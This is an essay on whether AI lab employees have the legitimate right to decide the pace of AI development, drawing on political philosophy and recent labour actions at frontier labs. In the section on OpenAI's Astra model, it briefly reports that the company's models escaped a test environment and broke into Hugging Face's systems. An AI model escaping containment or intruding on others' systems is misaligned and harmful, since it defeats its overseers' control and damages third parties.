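# Should AI Lab Employees Decide the Pace of AI Development? The Dispute over Legitimacy

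## What it means to decide the pace, and what makes a decision legitimate

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the world's most capable AI models and are known in the field as frontier labs. A few thousand researchers and engineers do the technical work there, and many of them worry about its pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case the need arises (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

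If enough AI lab employees spoke out, quit or refused to work, they could probably slow AI development, but whether they have the right to is disputed. AI affects almost everyone, and nobody elected these employees to decide how soon it arrives. Nobody elected their executives either, and elected governments have so far intervened only occasionally. Thinking a slowdown is a good or bad idea doesn't commit someone to a view on whether employees have the right to try to bring one about.

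### How companies set the pace today

The pace of AI development is how soon companies build and release AI systems above a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines "pacing" AI as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop systems above a specified level. That date results from many smaller choices, most of which executives make, and no one at a lab picks it directly.

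A lab's managers influence the pace of AI development when they divide a limited stock of chips among training new models, running experiments, serving customers and watching models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. Lifland and colleagues would have the government control how labs divide their computing power. In one of their proposals, a lab would have to devote perhaps 70 percent to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety work that it publishes, leaving about 5 percent for everything else.

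Hiring also affects the pace, since more researchers can try more ideas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, lists headcount and computing power among the ordinary causes of faster progress. It distinguishes these from a newer cause, automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Research leaders choose how much of this work to hand over, and to which models. Anthropic has set a formal threshold for such automation, which it will count as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. Lifland and colleagues suggest a cap here as well, under which labs could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended some months earlier, perhaps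 nine.

Such thresholds are the most visible brake on development. A lab announces in advance which precautions must be in place once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. A staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and may act without them; under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

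Anthropic's board has a larger role when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk (the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose). The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must then give their approval, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the companies write these rules and can change them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training past a certain point unless it could be sure of safety. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

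Release dates come last, and OpenAI's Astra model illustrates how these decisions fit together. In early August 2026, internal tests left the company unable to rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it slowed development, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily informed the White House of the delay. OpenAI also had reason for caution because in July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that label, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*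 (2026). It released the model two days later, less than a month after the test results. The company applied its own rules to itself at every step.

Governments sometimes intervene in this process. That same summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials judged its capabilities too similar to those that had prompted the Anthropic restrictions. According to Nolan, these interventions followed few rules and offered little transparency. They also concerned access to finished models, which is only the last stage of the process.

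Rivals have a more constant influence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises the industry's view that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the ones with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Even someone who suspects that this argument is a convenient excuse can accept that competition works this way. It means that a company's chief executive and employees can decide the pace of their own company but only influence the pace of the world.

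### Four kinds of employee action

Employees who want a different pace can take four kinds of action, each of which leaves other people with less control over the decision than the one before.

Employees can speak publicly. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. They can also resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic that same week, rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports both cases. Employees can refuse work together, leaving a training run or a product without the people it needs. And they can block or overturn a decision the company has already made. For example, engineers who control the systems could hold up a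 launch that the chief executive has approved, or staff could force a board to reverse itself.

The usual appeal to freedom defends the milder of the four actions better than the stronger ones. Freedom of expression covers speaking, because a speaker adds a fact or an opinion and leaves the decision to whoever already held it. Quitting needs little more defence than the ordinary view that nobody owes an employer their labour for life, and the company can hire someone else. Neither principle obviously protects employees who keep their jobs but refuse the work. Their natural defence is conscience, the idea that no one should have to build what they believe is wrong.

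Conscience, though, is about one's own part in something. If six hundred engineers refuse at once to make the company change course, they are bargaining over an outcome that also affects customers, shareholders, patients who might have had a new drug sooner, and people in countries with no AI labs. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes the bargaining power of AI researchers and engineers to high demand for their skills and a short supply of them. It cites the Google employees who in 2018 pressed their company to back out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Without that scarcity, the company could quickly replace the six hundred engineers, and each refusal would be a private matter.

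Blocking goes further still, because employees then replace the judgement of whoever had the power to decide with their own. To defend that, they would have to show that the decision was rightly theirs.

This ranking is rough. A chief scientist's resignation may disrupt a company more than a refusal by fifty junior engineers, and a public letter that hints at mass departures is already close to a strike. How an action is meant to affect other people's choices, and how likely it is to succeed, matter more than what it is called.

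### The right to decide

Employees would need what political philosophers call legitimacy to block a decision, but not to quit. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, where ruling means making rules and attaching penalties or rewards to get others to comply. They point out that disputes about legitimacy concern both what decision-makers are morally permitted to do and whether others should treat them as having authority. If others should, they have a reason to go along with a rule, or at least not to obstruct it, whatever they think of its content. A club member, for example, has that kind of reason to follow a club rule that seems silly.

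Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind. Engineers in a lab don't issue rules to the world, so applying the idea to them means broadening legitimacy slightly, to the right to make a decision that binds other people or heavily affects them. This has some precedent, since Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both a strong government and a real democratic public, which is a fair description of international AI development.

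Buchanan and Keohane distinguish having a right to rule from being generally believed to have one, which they call "sociological" legitimacy. A poll in which most people trusted AI researchers over politicians would establish only that belief.

In arguments about AI, people mistake three other things for legitimacy: correctness, legality and power. A spectator may see a foul that the referee missed, but the call still belongs to the referee. Legality is closer to legitimacy, but a legal decision can still be illegitimate. Suppose the chair of a residents' association calls a meeting at the shortest notice the rules allow, knowing that most of the building is away, and votes through a costly change with two friends. The neighbours could say that those three had no right to settle the matter, even if they broke no law. Power also differs from legitimacy. A driver who parks across a shared driveway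 decides whether the people behind get to work that morning, but nobody thinks the driver has the right to make that decision.

So an engineer's being right about the danger does not settle who should decide, nor does a company's legal freedom to train what it likes or the ability of a few hundred people to halt a project. It also follows that a legitimate decision can be a bad one. A government could have the right to choose a fast pace and still be making a terrible mistake. Buchanan and Keohane intend this result. They argue that people disagree deeply about justice and need working institutions in the meantime, so the standard for deserving support must be lower than perfection.

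Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to distinguish two sources of such a right. Under input legitimacy, or government "by the people", a decision is binding because it derives from the preferences of those who live under it. Under output legitimacy, or government "for the people", a decision is binding because it serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve separately.

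Scharpf acknowledges that both kinds of legitimacy have weaknesses. If input means everyone's agreement, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. If it means majority rule, the minority has a reason to obey only as long as the majority considers the minority's welfare, which a hostile majority will not do. Output legitimacy requires someone to define the common interest, as well as safeguards against office holders who confuse it with their own. Scharpf has since written that he would give output priority, because solving shared problems is the basic justification for having rulers.

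He also points out that a democracy's decisions affect people abroad who never consented to them. In his example, the German central bank's interest rates could put French workers out of work, though French voters had no say in setting them. Most of humanity would likewise have no say in an American decision about the pace of AI, even a perfectly democratic one.

### Five tests

These ideas reduce to five questions to ask anyone who wants to decide the pace of AI, whether an engineer, a chief executive or a minister.

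- Authorisation: did those affected, or a body they accept, give the decider this power? Without that, even a wise decision is something done to people by strangers.
- Accountability: can those affected demand reasons, impose penalties or remove the decider? People who never answer for their mistakes have less cause to avoid them and less cause to admit them.
- Competence: does the decider understand the technology and its likely effects well enough to choose? Good intentions do not help much if the decider cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.
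- Conflict of interest: does the decider have a private stake, such as shares, salary or reputation, that could bend their judgement? Outsiders often cannot check the judgement itself, so they have to look at what might distort it.
- Reversibility: can others undo the decision later at a bearable cost? People can put up with a choice they had no part in far more easily if it does not close the matter for good.

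In Scharpf's terms, authorisation contributes to input legitimacy and competence to output legitimacy. Accountability seems to belong with input, though Scharpf also counts it as a safeguard of output, because the threat of losing office keeps officials working for the public. It also matters whom a decision-maker answers to. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires standards, information and the ability to impose sanctions, and they observe that the World Bank was highly accountable in this sense to its biggest donors. A chief executive who answers to a board is similarly accountable, but not to most of the people who will live with the result.

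The tests conflict with each other. Lab insiders, as Axios remarks, have the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing but also the strongest incentives to keep the race going, so competence tends to come with a conflict of interest. An elected official may have full authorisation but understand very little of what a training run involves.

Reversibility is the most contested, because the two sides disagree about whether the irreversible mistake would be to pause or to build something that no one can control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026, arguing that China would not join it and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

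Buchanan and Keohane had already used several standards at once, though theirs are different. They say an institution should not persist in serious injustice, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and should live up to its own stated procedures and goals. They call these "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Even meeting all three does not guarantee legitimacy, since outsiders may lack the facts to apply them and people disagree about what morality requires. An institution that fails one may still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to correct the failure.

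The five tests likewise work best for comparing possible deciders. But they have no set order of importance, so someone who puts authorisation first and someone who puts competence first can agree on every fact about the labs, their staff and the government and still disagree about who should decide.

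## What lab employees have actually asked for and done

In the clearest case of lab employees overturning a company's decision, OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive in November 2023 whom the board had just dismissed. Since then, employees worried about AI have mostly used milder means. They have written open letters, signed a petition that their bosses also signed, and in some cases resigned.

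### The revolt at OpenAI, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a legal duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' interests. That mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

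Within days of Altman's dismissal, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees (96 percent) had signed a letter to the directors. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal. Some investors also considered suing the board. Altman returned less than a week after he was fired, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

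Each signer was free to quit, but these employees made their leaving conditional on what the board did next, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on with the 32 people who hadn't signed. The directors still had their legal power but could no longer use it. In effect, the staff overturned a decision that belonged to the board, the one body at the company with a legal duty to humanity.

The employees had a reasonable defence. The directors had a duty to humanity but no mandate from it, since they chose their own successors and the public could not vote them out. They also gave staff very little explanation of what Altman had done wrong, which was poor accountability. Still, the employees had no mandate either, and many of them had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

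A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. Many people had seen the episode as a fight over pace between cautious directors and a hurried chief executive. The staff revolt still matters for pace because whoever runs a lab makes most of the choices that determine it. The revolt restored Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of AI acceleration, so staff power does not necessarily slow AI down.

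### The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

Seven months later, thirteen current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" the public about AI. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, accused it and its rivals of adopting a "move fast and break things" approach.

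The signers asked the companies for four commitments: to stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signers considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They also said that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. It abandoned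 the practice after journalists exposed it.

The signers of this letter asked for freedom to speak and protection for people who do. They did not ask for a say in what the labs build or when. Had the companies agreed to everything, executives and boards would still have made every decision, but the public would have been better informed. That would arguably have made their authority more legitimate, since the public can't demand reasons for taking a risk it has never heard of.

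An engineer who publishes confidential material decides alone that the danger outweighs the need for secrecy, and cannot undo the disclosure. The signers dealt with part of this problem by treating public disclosure as a last resort and accepting that companies may protect their trade secrets.

In May 2025 a bipartisan group of US senators took up the request by introducing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar companies from retaliating against staff who report certain AI dangers. The letter's effect on habits inside the labs is harder to judge. By September 2026 senior researchers still working at Anthropic were saying publicly, under their own names, that their industry's products could kill everyone. They may have been moved more by fear of the technology than by any promise of protection.

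### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

Pacing the Frontier attracted about a hundred times as many signatures as the Right to Warn letter. It is a short text that says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with the risk that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field.

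The signers end by asking the US government to "support an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the statement's website, Pacing the Frontier (2026). One such tool would be a way to verify that a rival who promised to slow down had done so. Nolan reports that some experts have compared this to nuclear arms control.

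If the US government had granted the request in full, no lab would have had to delay a training run. The signers wanted someone to develop a way to slow AI development, but they left open who should decide to use it and when.

That restraint helps to explain why so many people signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that people could sign without believing that it was time to slow down or accepting any particular view of the danger. The signers did disagree. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, could imagine urgently wanting a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop and promised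 followers to fight a permanent pause.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the statement's wording was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He describes the text fairly, though a blunter statement would probably have had fewer signers. Because the wording is soft, the signatures should not be counted as votes for a slowdown.

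The statement appeared on July 28, 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). It had 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by August 2, the figure in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Akrolsmir's copy of the launch-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and a handful from smaller labs and other technology companies. Most of those who gave a job title were researchers or engineers, but a recruiter and an account executive also signed.

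It is less clear how well anyone checked these people's employment. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) refers to "verified" signatories. Outsiders can look up most of the 867 people who gave their names on the launch-day list, but they have to trust the organisers about the 267 anonymous signers. The organisers knew more about some signers than they published. For example, an OpenAI employee known online as Roon reported signing under a real name, which the organisers replaced with the better-known pseudonym.

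Those 267 anonymous signers made up almost a quarter of the launch-day total. They were cautious even though some of the most powerful people in the industry had signed openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Sutskever, who by then had his own lab.

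Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reports. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

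Altman's remark doesn't show how much of the text came from OpenAI, but it makes Pacing the Frontier hard to describe as a revolt by the workforce. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the employees who signed were asking the government for the same thing as management. At Meta, by contrast, the 62 employees on the launch-day list took a position that their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was attacking in public. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

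The executives' signatures also drew the sharpest criticism. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of using safety as an excuse for rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Sinofsky's point applies to some extent to Amodei, who can delay a model, but very little to an engineer, who usually cannot. The signers replied that a company that stops alone only falls behind. That is a partial answer at best, since OpenAI slowed work on Astra a few weeks later without waiting for any international effort.

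At least one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said explicitly that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress, and described this as OpenAI's position too. Wolfe also wanted the labs to disclose more about training and internal use, because the public cannot make decisions about things it doesn't know. Wolfe's position is close to the opposite of claiming that employees should set the pace. In the four-part ranking of employee actions, signing the statement was a form of speech, addressed to a government that remained free to ignore it.

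### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were both on the July list. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Six weeks after the July list, he decided that signing was not enough. On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

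Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful as they were (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also called on other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (CTech).

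Coxon resigned because of where he thought the industry was heading. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the race would do to the company later, since people under pressure "have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and made it easier to justify pressing on. Outsiders can weigh his judgement about the industry's direction, but they cannot check it as they could check a claim that a company had broken its own rules.

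Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which matters because critics often accuse lab employees of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound more powerful. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but it would presumably lose value if governments adopted the ban he had in mind.

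Fortune (2026) counts at least four cases since 2023, before Coxon's departure, in which lab staff left over safety or issued a joint warning. Coxon's departure was unusual because senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to get one.

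Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that more senior employees were more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said he was speaking for himself. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building systems that researchers have no reliable way to align.

Hubinger and Marks shared much of Coxon's fear but stayed in their jobs. So employees who believe that AI could kill everyone can still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks the race will go on regardless may think they can do more good by working on safety inside a lab than by leaving.

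Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days and the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown. There is less sign that the post affected development itself. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had been training a model significantly more powerful than Astra since August 28. By mid-October, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. It would be hard to attribute either to one resignation.

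### Where the question of legitimacy arises

The question of legitimacy is sharpest in the OpenAI revolt. The board had the legal authority to fire Altman, and employees used their collective importance to the company to reverse that decision. They may have been right about Altman and the board's conduct, but they would still need to explain why the choice was theirs, particularly since the people the board was supposed to serve had no say in it.

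Coxon's resignation barely raises the question of legitimacy, since he left every decision with Anthropic. His appeal to colleagues goes a little further, because enough departures could stop a project. But he could only try to persuade them, and each could refuse. The Right to Warn letter raises the question even less, since its signers mainly wanted other people to have more information.

The part ordinary employees played in Pacing the Frontier is fairly easy to defend, because they petitioned a government, as anyone may. Their employers' role is a harder issue, because companies that help write a petition about their own regulation may shape the rules in their favour. This is an old problem with corporate lobbying, and it would exist even if no engineer had signed.

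None of these employees withheld their work to slow AI down. Other staff campaigns in 2026 came closer to a collective refusal, but they were about military uses of AI, as the Project Maven protest had been. In February more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and pressing their own employers to set limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's systems out of classified military work.

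A collective refusal meant to change the pace of AI development would be much harder to justify than a petition, because the pace affects nearly everyone and employees would be using the same leverage that OpenAI's staff used in 2023.

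## The case from conscience: no one must build what they believe is wrong

The simplest defence of employees who want to slow AI development begins with one engineer who refuses one task. It has four steps.

1. People are morally responsible for what they knowingly help others to do, as well as for what they do alone.
2. An employment contract does not remove that responsibility.
3. So an employee who sincerely believes that a project endangers other people may decline to work on it.
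4. The public has no claim on that employee's labour, so the employee does not need its permission.

### Responsibility for shared work

Hundreds of people at a frontier lab contribute to a large model, and most of them could truthfully say that it would have existed without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that this is no excuse. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, where no single bomber crew made much difference to how many people died. If people answered only for the difference they made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the raid. Kutz instead holds people accountable for what a group does when they intentionally play a part in it, however small or replaceable that part is.

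Exposing people to serious danger can wrong them even if they escape unhurt. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. Building AI could therefore be wrong even if the disaster a researcher fears, unlike the burning of Dresden, never happens.

The limits of a shared project are harder to define. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She now calls her old work "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). On Kutz's account, her share in the military work was slight because she never meant to contribute to it. Someone who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose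 model, has a larger share once they know that soldiers will use it too. Most frontier research is more like work on Gemini than work on power grids, because a better training method helps with every later capability, including the dangerous ones.

An employee's promise to an employer carries some moral weight. *High Liberalism, Strikes, and Direct Action*, a draft paper in political philosophy, accepts that breaching a contract is plausibly bad but argues that weightier reasons can make it right. It cites the argument that no contract can force people to work, because that would be slavery, so a contract can only attach penalties to not working. The company may still stop paying or dismiss someone who refuses, and conscience alone doesn't give them a right to keep the job.

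The argument protects sincere beliefs even when they are mistaken, so it can't establish which pace is right. A researcher convinced that AI will soon cure cancer could refuse, on the same grounds, to help build tools for slowing its development.

It also doesn't follow that refusing is always the best choice. In a 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that any theory on which George should obviously take the job leaves out his special relation to his own actions. Someone who agrees with Williams can still respect the safety researchers who fear what their labs are building and stay anyway. Under the argument from conscience, they may leave but don't have to.

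### Refusal and civil disobedience

In sections 55 and 56 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguishes two ways of disobeying the law for moral reasons. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who engage in it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal is noncompliance with a fairly direct legal order, such as a pacifist's refusal to serve in the army. The pacifist need not try to persuade anyone and may act on religious principles that few others share.

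Rawls was writing about citizens and states. An engineer who declines a manager's instruction usually breaks no law, so the engineer needs less justification than the pacifist. But Rawls's distinction still helps separate people who want no part in something from people who want everyone to stop.

Rawls set stricter conditions for civil disobedience. He would generally limit it to clear and substantial injustice, after ordinary appeals to the majority have failed. He also worried about many groups with equally good causes disobeying at once, and thought they might have to coordinate and hold back. Unlike a pacifist who simply stays out of the army, employees who want to change the pace of AI face this problem, because colleagues who want the opposite may be equally sincere.

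### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls feeling that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. He stayed on unhappily because, according to his remarks in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, no other scientist left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

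Rotblat left Los Alamos almost without protest. Security officials there had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues had no argument to answer, and the work went on without him. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August. Rotblat had resigned to end his own part in work he no longer believed was justified, not to stop the bomb, and he needed nobody's agreement to do that.

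Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed on the project. The most frequent answer was scientific curiosity. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's reason for staying until December resembles the one many AI researchers give, that a less careful rival might build the technology first. But his reason depended on a fact he could check, and he left when it changed. A researcher who stays because of China or a competing lab may find it much harder to say what news would lead them to leave.

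Rotblat became a political campaigner only after he left Los Alamos, where he hadn't been free to try to persuade the public. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Even so, he wrote forty years after leaving that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

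### Google and Project Maven

The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 wanted much more than to avoid working on it themselves. Maven used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for war, and several resigned. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management resisted at first but then chose not to renew the contract. Google also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

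The signers wanted all of Google to stop working on Maven, and most of them had never worked on it themselves. A transfer to another team would have satisfied a purely personal objection. Their campaign was closer in spirit to Rawls's civil disobedience than to a pacifist's refusal, though signing a petition broke no law. It was still fairly easy to defend, because Google's managers made the final decision and the Pentagon could continue Maven with other contractors, which it did.

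The concession also proved reversible. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. A year later, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". News of the deal broke hours after more than 560 employees published their letter against classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and one employee told Nolan that the number of signers later reached about a thousand.

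The contract includes a statement that Google's technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks.

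Several employees left over the military work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned in June. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes sending the lab's chief executive a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and resigning after Google signed anyway.

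Turner had considered a strike and a mass resignation at the start of the campaign and judged both ineffective. Turner thought a hundred ordinary engineers mattered less to Google than ten who were hard to replace, or perhaps than just its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean left in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. If Turner is right, a refusal's effect on a company depends on who refuses, not on how strongly they object or how good their reasons are.

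### From one refusal to many

In May 2026, some of Google DeepMind's London staff turned to trade unions to seek an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The argument from conscience supports the first demand much better than the second. An individual right to refuse would let a researcher avoid military work while Google assigned it to somebody else, whereas ending military use would settle the question for the whole company, including colleagues who think the work is right.

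It seems right that an engineer who believes a project will kill people should try to prevent the deaths, as well as refuse to work on it. But the reason to prevent the deaths comes from the danger, and everyone who knows about the danger has that reason, whether or not they work at the lab. A neighbour who learned of the project would also have a reason to try to stop it. Nobody would conclude that the neighbour had the right to decide whether it went ahead, so employees who claim that right need a further argument.

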